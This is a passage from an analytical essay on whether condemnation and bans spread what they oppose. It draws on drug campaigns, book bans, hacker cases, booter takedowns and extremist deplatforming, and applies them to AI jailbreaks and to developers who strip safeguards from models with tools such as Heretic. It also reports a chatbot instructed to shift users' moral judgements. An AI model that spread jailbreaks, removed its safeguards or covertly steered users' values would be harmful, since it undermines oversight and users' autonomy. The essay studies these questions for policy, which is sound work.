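The best-known evidence that a public campaign increased the conduct it opposed comes from the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which the US government began in the late 1990s to discourage teenagers from using drugs. Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, surveyed nationally representative groups of young people at home in four rounds between September 1999 and June 2004, with 8,117 participants in the first round and 5,126 in the fourth. Participants reported how many advertisements they had seen, whether they used marijuana and what they thought of it.

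Most of the analyses found no effect. But young people who had seen more advertisements by the third round were more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth. The association was 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. This means that in about 55 or 56 of every 100 pairs who differed both in how many advertisements they had seen and in whether they had started, the one who had started had seen more. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.22, so the data were only just inconsistent with no effect.

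A campaign with no effect could produce such a result by chance if researchers tested enough outcomes. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive. But there was some further evidence of harm. Exposure in one round also predicted weaker intentions to avoid marijuana and weaker anti-drug norms in the next. Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes a government auditors' report that found higher rates of starting marijuana use over the whole campaign among some groups, including girls and the youngest teenagers.

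The campaign ran nationally, so the researchers could not randomly keep some teenagers from seeing it. In an appendix to its official evaluation, Westat, the research company that ran the surveys, explains that anyone who claims the advertisements caused the difference must assume that no unmeasured trait explains both the exposure and the drug use, and that the drug use did not cause the exposure. Westat addressed the first assumption by adjusting for known differences between teenagers, and the second by comparing exposure in one survey round with behaviour in the next. These methods could still miss some differences. For example, a teenager who was about to try marijuana might already have been going out less, watching more television or paying more attention to advertisements about drugs.

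Even if the advertisements did cause some teenagers to start, reactance may not be the reason. The evaluators' 2004 report, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, suggested that the campaign made teenagers think marijuana use was common among their peers. Teenagers who started for that reason would be conforming rather than rebelling. A follow-up project listed on Grantome, a research grant database, proposed to test explanations from five theories, including reactance.

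The details fit reactance poorly. The auditors found no effect on young people who already used marijuana, although they had the most obvious freedom to defend and Li and Shi found stronger reactance about habitual behaviour. The harm among girls is also hard to explain by reactance, because the forbidden-fruit effect in Bushman and Cantor's review was almost entirely male. If the advertisements backfired by making drug use look normal rather than by provoking reactance, critics who warn that thousands of people are stripping safeguards from AI models may likewise persuade a hesitant developer that the practice is ordinary.

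Scheier (2011), however, reported that the campaign had positive effects. *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms* reviews a study of 2,993 adolescents, which found that existing users who liked the advertisements later used less cannabis, though they may have liked them because they already wanted to cut down. Research quoted by Drug Policy Facts also linked lower uptake to a relaunched version of the campaign that presented refusing drugs as a form of independence.

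Aggressive campaigns against other habits have succeeded, so aggression alone doesn't make a campaign backfire. Florida launched an aggressive anti-tobacco campaign for teenagers in 1998, with a budget of $78 million for the whole programme. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* describes the media campaign as particularly effective in reducing youth tobacco use.

### Banned books found new readers

The strongest recent evidence that bans can backfire on actual behaviour comes from American libraries. In *Book Bans in American Libraries*, Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025) studied how borrowing changed after school districts and public libraries withdrew books, many of them about race, gender or sexuality. A company that supplies libraries provided monthly figures from 38 states for January 2021 to June 2022.

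The researchers compared the change in borrowing of each banned book with the change for 349 other books that had been about as popular but were on different subjects. This comparison removes any increase that comes from a general rise in reading. Borrowing of the two groups had moved in parallel before the bans. In the six months after a title's first ban anywhere in the country, borrowing of the 25 most frequently banned books rose by 12% relative to the comparison books.

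The researchers found no measurable effect for the other 443 banned titles, and the average rise across all 468 was only 1.6%. The increase among the top 25 came entirely from books by less experienced authors and was concentrated in those that drew a lot of attention on Twitter. Readers apparently learned of these books from the dispute. Well-known authors gained nothing, probably because people had already heard of them.

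Publicity explains this pattern better than reactance does. Borrowing of the books rose by 11.2% in states with no bans and by about 12.5% in states with bans. If people were borrowing them mainly to reassert a lost freedom, the gap should have been larger. In another version of the analysis, which treats each state's bans as unrelated to those elsewhere, the estimated effect in the banning state is 34%, so anger at a local ban may have increased borrowing too. Under reactance theory, people can also react to seeing somebody else lose a freedom, but that would be hard to distinguish from curiosity.

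Records from the Seattle Public Library show that after the books were banned elsewhere, children borrowed them about 19% more than comparable books. The increase was clearest among children who had not recently borrowed anything about race or gender identity, so the bans seem to have helped the books reach new readers. But the national figures don't show borrowing at individual libraries, so they can't show how many readers lost access where a ban applied. They also can't show what would happen if every library removed a book.

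Nobody measured whether the authors wrote more. Downloading a model is the closest equivalent to borrowing a book, so condemnation could increase downloads of an obscure model without leading its maker or anyone else to publish another. Most uncensored models would be unaffected, because critics never mention them by name. The greatest risk would come from a widely shared attack on an unknown maker, since the accounts that already dominate downloads, like the famous authors, have less to gain from publicity.

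The campaigners may have gained too. After a state's first ban, Republican candidates for the House of Representatives in Republican-leaning states received about 30% more in small donations, relative to Democrats. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because other events could have affected donations. If the bans did increase donations, people can profit from condemning something even while their condemnation spreads it, which gives them little reason to stop.

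### When a chatbot refuses or lectures

The experiments closest to AI involve chatbots that refuse requests. Refusal differs from condemnation because it withholds something from the user. Criticism of a release takes nothing away from its maker unless a host or funder acts on it. When makers complain about lost freedom, they are mostly complaining about refusals.

People dislike blunt refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 participants judged 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Compared with flat refusals, answers that gave general information without the details needed to do harm reduced negative perceptions by more than half. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier research in which users found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than refusals that gave an explanation or redirected them.

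Being lectured also annoys some people. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) examines reactance to different styles of chatbot feedback. Some participants called the chatbot "rude" or "snarky", and one was startled by its "aggression". Another found it strange that the chatbot questioned a decision not to vote. Several saw chatbots as tools and did not want them to imitate human emotions, much as Hartford does not want his computer to argue with him.

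Annoyance at being refused may not last. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about chatbots that refuse requests for emotional support. On average, respondents rated the long-term psychological effects of refusals more favourably (4.07) than the short-term effects (3.49). However, only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal, and the professionals might have been judging what was good for patients.

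A chatbot can also change people's moral views without provoking them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports this effect from a chatbot instructed to shift users' judgements of an immoral act within five minutes, using questions and comparisons and without judging the user. This is evidence that moral argument from a machine can persuade, but it is weak evidence about condemnation, which the instructions ruled out.

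Ratings of frustration can't show whether a refusal makes people want the answer more. Grosse and Ebert's survey of people who had tried to get round refusals can't show this either, because those people may have wanted the answer just as much before they were refused.

An experiment could test whether disapproval makes people want an answer more. Participants would all ask a chatbot for the same harmless but sensitive information. The chatbot would refuse some of them and call the request wrong, and it would report a technical fault to the others. Everyone would then have ten minutes to try an uncensored model or do something else. Neither group would have received the answer, so if the people who met disapproval tried the uncensored model more often, the disapproval itself would have provoked them.

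### From students to developers

Most of the people in these experiments were students, schoolchildren or members of the public, and most of the messages were about their own health. A developer whom hundreds of researchers denounce by name is in a very different position. Some of the differences would make defiance more likely than in the experiments, and others less.

A developer condemned for releasing a model might react more strongly than a student who reads a leaflet about flossing. The student has little at stake and nobody watching. A developer who has published many models is defending a habit, and may also believe that he is defending free expression. He has to respond in front of people who know him, and he might refuse to withdraw the model only because withdrawing it could look like admitting he was wrong. That would look like reactance from outside, but his motive would be to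 protect his reputation.

Other differences suggest a weaker effect on what a developer does. In the film experiments, participants could express defiance by circling a higher number. Publishing a model takes at least some work, although tools such as Heretic have reduced it, and the developer can lose a job or an account over it. The forceful messages in the experiments also contained orders, while many public criticisms are about a release that has already happened. Calling a release irresponsible threatens the developer's freedom only if he takes it as a demand about the next one.

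The reason for the request also differs. Ma and colleagues excluded studies of behaviour that benefits other people, such as organ donation, so their results are about people told to look after themselves. Critics of a reckless release want the developer to avoid harming strangers. The developer may find this criticism harder to dismiss as none of the critics' business, or may resent it more because it is an accusation.

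The experiments therefore give good reason to expect angry replies from condemned developers, but only weak reason to expect more releases. Angry replies might take the place of releases, since insulting a critic is an indirect way to restore a threatened freedom. Watching someone else defy the threat is another. A forum member who resents AI safety researchers, but would never publish a model himself, can get some satisfaction from cheering for someone who did. His reactance would then add to the condemned developer's prestige without increasing the number of models released.

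## Do hackers gain standing from official condemnation?

Participants in the reactance experiments mostly reacted alone, so the results can't show whether a group admires members who defy outsiders. Hackers are a better test because governments and companies have denounced them for decades. They also resemble jailbreakers and makers of uncensored models more than most groups do, since all of them share software and tricks online. The word "hacker" covers both people who write software for the love of it and people who break into other people's computers.

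### What earns rank

The anthropologist Coleman studied the first kind in *Coding Freedom* (2013). She did most of her fieldwork in San Francisco among programmers who make free software, which anyone may copy, study and change. Many of them worked on Debian, a free operating system. The programmers were proud that their software was often as good as commercial software, and they believed that people should rise by ability. Debian tests applicants on their technical skill and their grasp of the project's principles before making them full members. Sharing code matters too, because programmers can judge one another's work only if they can read it.

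These programmers do defy authority, but they like to do it cleverly. Copyright normally lets an owner stop other people from copying a work. Many free software projects instead use a licence that relies on copyright to guarantee that everyone may copy, and using it breaks no law.

In *A Sociology of Hackers* (1998), the sociologists Tim Jordan and Paul Taylor studied people who break into computers. They found that recognition from other hackers was one motive, along with curiosity, a feeling of power and boredom with ordinary life. But an intruder can get credit for a break-in only by telling someone about it, which makes arrest more likely, so pressure from the police makes it harder for these hackers to gain prestige.

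*Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) describes the ranks in criminal hacking communities. A very small group at the top finds new weaknesses in computer systems, and a slightly larger one packages them as tools. Below them are the "skids", novices who run tools they didn't make. At the edges are people with no technical skill, who buy services or run scams. Newcomers can climb by learning to make tools. The culture is openly anti-authoritarian, but someone who offers only defiance stays near the bottom.

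Collier and colleagues think some unskilled activities still tie people to hacker culture because they are deviant, exciting or political. But the administrators of criminal services seldom earn respect for getting round bans and avoiding the police, though they become quite ingenious at it, because other people notice their work only when it fails. Prestige seems to need an audience, and that audience can disapprove of showing off. In Anonymous, a loose movement of hackers and activists, participants often turned on members who sought personal fame.

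### A DVD program in haiku

On 6 October 1999 Jon Johansen, a 16-year-old Norwegian, posted a short program called DeCSS to a mailing list. He had written it with two anonymous developers, according to Reason's *code is speech* (2013). It decrypted DVDs, so people could copy them or play them without licensed software. By the end of the year hundreds of websites offered it. In January 2000 Norwegian police searched Johansen's home, and a federal judge in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take DeCSS off its website. The magazine obeyed but linked to other people's copies until the judge banned the links too in August.

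Many programmers thought the courts were suppressing speech. The Laboratorium's *If Code Is Law, Then Coders Are Lawyers* (2012) describes the dispute as a collision between expanding copyright law and a free software movement that wanted fewer restrictions. Seth Schoen, a programmer, rewrote DeCSS as a series of haiku, which Jotwell places in a long hacker tradition of playing with language. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, put a gallery of versions online, including a sung one. These versions made it harder for a judge to separate speech from software.

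In 2001 an American appeals court upheld the order against *2600* despite the protests, though it agreed that code is a form of speech. In 2002 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, gave Johansen and his co-writers an award. Norwegian courts acquitted him twice in 2003. He later bypassed the copy protection on Apple's music and co-founded a software company.

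Johansen's fame is some of the best evidence for a prestige effect among hackers. According to the Norwegian court, one of his anonymous partners worked out how to decrypt the discs, while Johansen wrote the part of the program that users saw. If skill alone earned fame, the partner should have been more famous. The prosecution probably helped make Johansen famous as "DVD Jon". However, he was the only one of the three whose name anyone knew, so he might have become fairly well known without a trial.

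A group can applaud someone for breaking a rule and still decline to break it. *Code is Speech* (Coleman, 2009) gives Debian a prominent place in its account of the DeCSS protests, yet Debian has kept DVD-decryption software out of its own archive because of the legal risk.

Protest achieved more in a related case. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he spoke in Las Vegas about weaknesses in e-book protection. Programmers began protesting, and within a week of the arrest Adobe, the software company that had complained about him, withdrew its support for the prosecution. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted his employer.

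### The number on Digg

In February 2007 a member of a hobbyist forum found a 32-digit number that helped to unlock HD DVDs and Blu-ray discs. In April the body that licensed the discs' encryption, AACS, wrote to websites demanding that they remove the number. On 1 May Digg, a site where users voted for news stories they liked, began deleting posts that contained it.

Users kept submitting the number until it filled the front page, and more than 15,000 people voted for one such post. That evening Kevin Rose, a founder of Digg, gave in and put the number in the headline of his own blog post. A Google search for the number found 9,410 pages that afternoon, nearly 300,000 the next morning, and about 700,000 by the end of the week.

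The deletions almost certainly caused most of this, because the number had been public for almost three months and nothing else happened that day to make people want it. The licensing body never sued Digg. It had already arranged for new discs to use a different key, but hobbyists published that one too within weeks.

But hardly anyone can have gained standing as a hacker by pasting a number that hundreds of thousands of others were pasting. The person who found it used a pseudonym and had already won admiration on the forum in February, before the letters went out. Most of the people who posted the number did not go on to copy a film. They were objecting to the deletions, and posting it took a few seconds and carried almost no risk of a lawsuit because so many others were doing the same.

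### Printable guns

Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, and his group, Defense Distributed, planned to publish files from which anyone with a 3D printer could make a gun. In 2012 the fundraising site Indiegogo froze the group's campaign, and a manufacturer took back the printer it had leased to Wilson. That December Thingiverse, a site for sharing printable designs, removed gun parts, so the group set up its own site. These refusals delayed the project but also gave Wilson a story to tell. *Wired* magazine named him one of the 15 most dangerous people in the world before he had released files for a complete gun.

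Wilson released the files for a mostly plastic pistol in early May 2013, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The US State Department then told him to take them down while it decided whether he had broken weapons export rules. Wilson complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites. The order came after those downloads, so it cannot have caused them, but months of alarmed news coverage may have.

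In 2015 Wilson sued the government, arguing that the files were speech. By then Defense Distributed was selling a machine for finishing metal gun parts, and the sales helped pay for the case. The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let him publish, but several states sued and a federal judge blocked the release within days. Wilson sold the files by post instead. He left the company that September after police charged him with an unrelated crime, but later returned.

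Wilson gained more from official opposition than Johansen or Digg's users did. It brought him publicity, donors and customers, and it didn't stop him. Unlike them, he wanted a confrontation from the start. His admirers were mostly libertarians and gun-rights supporters, so his case shows that defiance can make someone a political celebrity, but it is weaker evidence about standing among programmers.

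### Famous failures

People remember these three cases because the orders failed publicly. Companies send enormous numbers of takedown notices and almost none causes a revolt, so counting only the revolts would make prohibition look much less effective than it is.

Even with DVDs, the outcome depended on what people were doing. While copies of DeCSS circulated freely, including one written as a haiku, a Missouri company called 321 Studios sold a DVD-copying program in shops. The film studios could not stop those copies, but they could put 321 Studios out of business because it had an address, staff and a product on the shelves. A court ordered it to stop selling the program in February 2004, and it closed that August.

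### When police went after people who sell attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or somebody's home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. "Booters" are websites that sell these attacks, usually for $10 to $20 a month. Many of their customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how attacks changed after police acted against these services.

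They recorded attacks with decoy computers that booters tried to use, and checked the results against the running totals that booters display to attract customers. Then they built a statistical model of how many attacks to expect each week from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and school holidays. Attacks fell well below the expected number on five occasions, each close to a known event.

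| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| American court sentences a maker of the Mirai attack network, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
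| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three people, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The longest effect came when the owner of HackForums, a large forum where booters advertised and customers compared them, closed its booter section after a phone call from an FBI agent. The Mirai figure is less reliable because police were also taking other action at the time. Overall, Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from publicised court cases. They also cite research by Isak Ladegaard in which revenue at online drug markets rose after a high-profile sentence, so the effect of punishment may vary by trade.

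In one clear case, a takedown appeared to provoke more attacks. After Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, and the researchers presume these were reprisals. But the country had received only about 2% of recorded attacks that February, so the reprisals would have added roughly 3 attacks for every 100 expected worldwide. Total attacks worldwide still fell by 21%.

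The researchers looked for unusual falls in attacks and then matched them to events, so they were less likely to notice a worldwide rise. Other evidence also indicates that takedowns reduce attacks, though not for long. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic across large networks after the FBI's action and found a temporary reduction. One booter soon resumed business at a new address.

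### Advertisements that warned searchers

The National Crime Agency, a British police body, tried a gentler approach. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025).

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the US, where nobody saw the advertisements. They set both series to 100 in June 2016 and measured how steeply each rose. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. While the advertisements ran, the US slope increased to 6.8 but the UK slope fell to −0.1, which is almost flat. Attacks on the UK began to grow again a couple of months after the campaign ended.

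This comparison is better than most of the evidence on condemnation, though it isn't an experiment. The British court sentenced the vDOS defendant only days before the campaign began, which could explain some of the early difference but probably not six months of it. The researchers also counted victims rather than attackers, on the assumption that most people attack targets in their own country. Similar advertisements elsewhere in Europe had mixed effects.

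Collier and colleagues doubt that the advertisements worked mainly through fear of punishment. Booter users had long told one another that the attacks were harmless and practically legal, and the warnings contradicted this before newcomers joined in. The advertisements also gave nobody a chance to be a hero, because each person saw the warning alone while searching and could drop the idea without anyone knowing.

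### No rally around the sellers

In a much larger takedown in December 2022, police seized 49 addresses belonging to 48 booters, then 13 more addresses the following May. Vu and colleagues found that the first wave cut attacks by 20% to 40% for six weeks at most, and some of that drop may have been the usual dip around Christmas. The second had little effect. Just over half of the first group of booters came back, typically within a day, but their new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The other 23 did not return, and two of their owners tried to sell their code or find freelance work.

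If official condemnation raised a booter operator's standing, his followers should have rallied to him after the seizure. Vu and colleagues counted activity in the seized booters' channels on Telegram, a messaging app. Over two months, messages fell from about 1,000 a week to 300, replies from about 200 to 100, and emoji reactions from about 300 to fewer than 100. Some customers must have left because the service was down, and people can admire an operator without posting or reacting. Still, these counts give no sign that *g*, the esteem gained among insiders in the two-audience model, was large.

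Five years earlier, forum users had mostly dismissed British police as unskilled, but by 2023 more of them expected arrests and fewer claimed that booters were legal. The trade has survived, however. In April 2026 police in 21 countries took down another 53 addresses, made four arrests and sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026).

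### A dull job

One reason nobody rallied may be that running a booter is dull. For the 2021 study of cybercrime as work, Collier and colleagues interviewed eleven people who ran or maintained booters, and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 underground forums. Operators spent their days repairing servers, replacing closed payment accounts and answering angry customers. The researchers kept hearing about these chores, although they had expected to learn about criminal practices.

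At first, some of them liked how undemanding the work was. One described being able to "sit in my chair, smoke weed and still make money". But they learned little that would raise their rank as hackers, and after a year or so many were sick of the work. Another had "lost all motivation" and left. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the researchers' own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, concludes that people leave this work because of burnout far more often than because of prosecution.

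That makes repeated takedowns more useful than they look. Even if a booter returns the next day, its operator has had to spend another evening on repairs. Official warnings usually stress how skilled, dangerous and rich cybercriminals are, which may attract the teenagers they are meant to deter. The researchers have also suggested that officials instead say that most of the work is tedious, badly paid and low in status. This is a sensible idea and fits the contempt that skilled hackers already have for skids, but nobody has tested whether this message, or open ridicule, keeps people out.

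### Where jailbreaks and uncensored models fit

In the cases where a prohibition spread what it banned, supporters could join in for free, thought they were defending free speech, and could protest by copying the banned material. Booter customers were paying for a service, so when it stopped working they had little reason to defend the seller.

A jailbreak is most like the number on Digg. It can be a few lines of text that anyone can repost, and a company that tried to suppress one would probably spread it. The credit would go mainly to whoever found it, since early jailbreakers prized originality. Publicity also makes a jailbreak stop working sooner, because the company can change its model to block it. Some companies pay people to report jailbreaks privately.

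Uncensored models have less in common with DeCSS. Their makers talk about censorship, as the defenders of DeCSS did, and anyone can copy the files. But the files are far too large to print on a T-shirt or turn into a poem, as people did with DeCSS, and most people need a hosting site to download them. Critics have also mostly condemned these models rather than banned them. A court order against publishing one would give its maker a much better cause, because the maker could claim a free-speech violation and supporters would have a trial to follow.

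Hackers usually judge each other by skill, so Weidmann can claim status for writing Heretic, while someone who only runs it on a new model is closer to a script kiddie. A critic who calls such a user a formidable threat may be giving him credit that other programmers would not.

The work most like running a booter is the supply work around the models, such as making compressed copies on request. Anyone who sells access to an uncensored model as an online service also has to keep servers running, take payments and deal with complaints. Repeated removals would make these jobs more tiresome, and customers might go elsewhere, as booter customers did.

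Calling the work dull might put off people who are thinking of doing it every day. It would mean little to someone who uses Heretic to publish a single model. Critics could tell that person that using Heretic is easy and impresses nobody, but that might encourage hesitant beginners by showing them they could do it.

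## Do extremist groups gain from being condemned and banned?

Booter customers gradually left after police condemned the sellers, but they had only wanted a working service. Members of violent extremist groups often want to belong to something that frightens outsiders, so if condemnation raises anyone's standing, it should raise theirs. Governments condemn some of these groups as severely as they can, by making membership a crime.

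### Communities that honour attackers

Some neo-Nazis on the messaging app Telegram call people who have committed racist mass murders "saints". GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, describes how these neo-Nazis glorified one attacker after another in 2019 and then added killers from earlier years. By 2020 a list of 50 "saints" was circulating. One image from 2019 ranked murderers by how many people they had killed and urged viewers to get onto the "leaderboard", according to ISD's *Dismantling digital terror* (2025). GNET's *The Lineage of Violence* describes the honours as a deliberate attempt to encourage more attacks.

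These communities plainly admire people whom everyone else condemns, but it is less clear that the condemnation is the reason. Every mass murder horrifies outsiders, so nobody can compare a condemned attack with one that outsiders ignored. A ranking by number of deaths suggests that the communities admire attackers for the killing itself.

Outsiders' reactions probably matter more in 764, a loose online network whose members groom and blackmail children into harming themselves or others. Members gain status by doing shocking things and showing each other the evidence, known as "clout chasing". Some treat the risk of arrest as a badge of honour. Mehra (2026) argues in *The Designation of 764 Network* that status and notoriety seem to motivate many members more than ideology does. Because a police warning can give them the notoriety they want, 764 resembles the gangs in Cohen's *Delinquent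 Boys* more closely than any group of hackers does.

### Terrorist listing as a badge of honour

In April 2024 Britain became the first country to ban Terrorgram, the network of Telegram channels that did most to promote the "saints". Britain had never before used this power against an online network, according to ProtectUK, an official counter-terrorism site. Members and supporters can now go to prison for up to 14 years (Farrell-Molloy, *The proscription of Terrorgram as a terrorist organisation in the UK*). In December 2025 Canada added Terrorgram, 764 and a third violent network to its own list, and became the first country to list 764 (Government of Canada, 2025). Banks there must freeze the groups' property, and nobody may provide the groups with financial services.

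Mehra worries that a terrorist listing could make 764 seem more important to its own members. It might also achieve little, because the name works like an "overcoat" that members can swap for another. But she also thinks a listing warns the public, helps police in different countries work together, and spares platforms from deciding for themselves what counts as terrorist material. She recommends that governments list such groups sparingly and prosecute members for ordinary crimes where they can.

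Her worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction. Nobody has measured whether 764 recruited more people, or whether its members gained standing, after Canada's decision. It would also be hard to separate the effect of the listing from that of earlier publicity, because members already had plenty of official attention. *Fury and Void* (Mehra and Hartgers, 2025) describes a warning from the European police agency Europol and a mention of groups like 764 in a Dutch terrorism assessment that June.

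ISD, a research organisation that tracks extremism, has reconstructed the history of the Terrorgram network. In early 2021 Telegram banned dozens of the network's channels. Its leading members responded by forming a smaller and better organised group, the Terrorgram Collective, which produced long publications instead of running hundreds of channels. The bans therefore seem to have made the core more disciplined. Followers in contact with senior members later carried out attacks in Slovakia and Brazil.

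But the Collective depended on a few capable people. In 2022 police arrested one leader, and another learned that he was under investigation. Two less capable organisers took over, and further arrests had broken up the Collective by late 2024. Posts from neo-Nazi accounts of this kind fell by nearly 72% between August and November that year.

The terrorist listings did little to cause the network's collapse. Britain banned it when it was already in decline, and the United States and Australia imposed sanctions only after it had collapsed. Telegram had also become stricter after French police arrested its chief executive in August 2024. Still, if being listed brought much prestige, the British ban should have attracted new supporters or leaders, and ISD reports no such revival.

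Terrorgram remained dangerous after its collapse, because even a mostly inactive group can inspire people who never belonged to it. Teenagers who carried out two American school shootings the following winter left writings that cited Terrorgram's publications or attackers linked to it, among many other influences.

### Two forums that Reddit closed

Social media companies ban far more groups than governments do, and the members' later posts show how they reacted. A ban can reduce the number of people a group reaches while making its remaining members more extreme, so these two outcomes need to be considered separately.

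In 2015 Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, closed a forum that mocked fat people and another devoted to racist abuse of Black Americans. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed 22,211 users of the first forum and 3,347 of the second. They matched each user with someone who posted in similar forums that Reddit had left open, and whose account was about the same age and had a similar number of posts and similar votes from other users.

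About 21% of users from the forum about fat people stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. Users who stayed posted about as often as their matches but wrote much less abuse. They had used hateful words more often than their matches before the bans, and this gap shrank by 91% among users of the first forum and 81% among users of the second.

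Some of that fall was probably automatic, since these users could no longer post in the forums where such words were normal. The researchers also took the words from the banned forums' own vocabulary, so they could have missed new slang. Most reassuringly, hateful language did not rise significantly in the forums these users moved to. Users tried to replace the banned forums, but Reddit closed some of the replacements and the others died out within weeks. The study can't show what people wrote after leaving Reddit.

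### Communities that moved to their own sites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that did leave Reddit. One was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most users from posting in February 2020. The other, which Reddit banned in November 2017, was for "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. Organisers of both set up their own websites. The researchers collected more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

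The number of people posting fell from about 80,000 to 38,500 in the Trump community and from about 18,100 to 2,300 in the incel community. When the communities moved, daily posts dropped by 55% and 73% of their earlier averages, respectively, and fewer newcomers joined.

Both communities had far fewer people posting after the bans, but the number of posts soon recovered to nearly its earlier level or above it. Over the full 120 days, the incel site had about 411,000 posts, compared with about 358,000 collected from Reddit before the ban. The community had been growing quickly, and the 73% measures a sudden break in that growth rather than a lasting loss of output. The Trump community's total fell by only about 10%, from 2.95 million posts to 2.67 million, partly because posting surged after police killed George Floyd in May 2020.

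The rise in posts per person could mean that the bans had made members more fervent. To check, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced people who used the same name on both sites, 8,651 from the Trump community and 286 incels. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit, and after the move they typically posted less, by about 43% in the Trump community and 31% among the incels. Posts per person rose mainly because casual members had dropped out.

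Posts in the Trump community did become more hostile. The researchers used software to rate posts that mentioned the community's usual targets, such as Democrats. The share rated toxic rose by 42% when the community moved, then slowly declined. Casual members dropping out can't explain all of the rise, because the toxic share also rose by about 32% among people the researchers could trace. In the incel community, the share of toxic posts did not change significantly.

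Some members may have been writing what they had always wanted to write, now that Reddit's moderators no longer deleted their posts, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they had become more extreme. If the 42% applied to every post, the Trump community would still have produced about 36% fewer toxic posts just after the move, because posting had fallen to 45% of its earlier level (0.45 × 1.42 ≈ 0.64). But that reduction would have disappeared once posting returned to its earlier level.

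### Facebook's removal of leaders

The clearest evidence of a backlash comes from Facebook. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi, who worked for its parent company, Meta, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred leading members of a hate organisation at once. They followed 26,359 people who had seen or responded to the removed members' posts but kept their own accounts.

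Facebook removed each organisation's leaders when investigators had enough evidence, so the removals happened at different times. This let Thomas and Wahedi compare followers of organisations that had just lost their leaders with followers of organisations that Facebook had not yet acted against. They used Facebook's own software to identify hateful posts. In a longer, 73-day analysis, they added a comparison group of similar users who had not been following any of these organisations.

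Followers usually saw about 4.9 hateful posts per day, and this fell by almost 0.5 on average. They also saw fewer hateful posts by other people, so deleting the leaders' posts doesn't fully explain the drop. Followers wrote slightly fewer hateful comments too.

The quarter who had viewed most of the leaders' posts at first moved the other way, reading and writing more hateful material and interacting more with other followers. But within two months they were reading and writing less of it than they would have without the removals. The removals seem to have provoked them only temporarily, though the study can't show whether the angriest people had started venting on another site. Meta also had an interest in showing that its policy worked, and outsiders can't check the individual records.

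### When other sites are waiting

People who can easily go elsewhere may not reduce their activity at all. Parler, a social network popular on the American right, was offline for about six weeks after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) found in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* that Parler's users made up for the lost activity on similar sites.

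A ban can also tie people more closely to the site they move to. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied Gettr, another such network, and compared users whom Twitter had banned with users who still had Twitter accounts. The banned users were more likely to stay active on Gettr, as Iannaccone's account of commitment would predict for people with fewer alternatives. But the two groups posted similar content, so the banned users were not noticeably more extreme.

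Casual members tend to leave when a site becomes inconvenient. HackerNoon's *How hard is it to deplatform online hate communities* describes a campaign that forced a hate forum offline repeatedly for several weeks. About 87% of casual users left, but half the core members stayed. Total activity fell by about half. The campaign also attracted newcomers, whose posts became more toxic during their first few weeks. Then the campaigners lost interest, and the forum returned to its usual address.

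The main studies of bans point to a smaller audience more consistently than to a more extreme core:

| Removal | Effect on reach | Effect on those who remained | Period after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit closes two forums | More users left Reddit than in the matched groups | Used far fewer hateful words | About 5 to 7 months |
| Trump community moves | 52% fewer people posting | More toxic posts | 4 months |
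| Incel community moves | 87% fewer people posting | No significant change in toxic posts | 4 months |
| Facebook removes leaders | Followers saw about 10% less hateful content | Closest followers became more hateful, then less | Up to 73 days |

None of these studies followed people for as long as a year, so they could have missed a slow hardening over several years. They also measured public posts, so if the most committed members moved to private chats, their communities would look calmer than they were.

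### Messages that moved some people the wrong way

Governments also try to argue people out of extremism. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* (Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues, 2020) tested messages against the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS) on 886 American Muslims from a commercial survey panel, who were not ISIS supporters. Each participant read either one of nine messages or a neutral text about political systems, then rated statements such as "I would consider joining this group" from 1 to 7.

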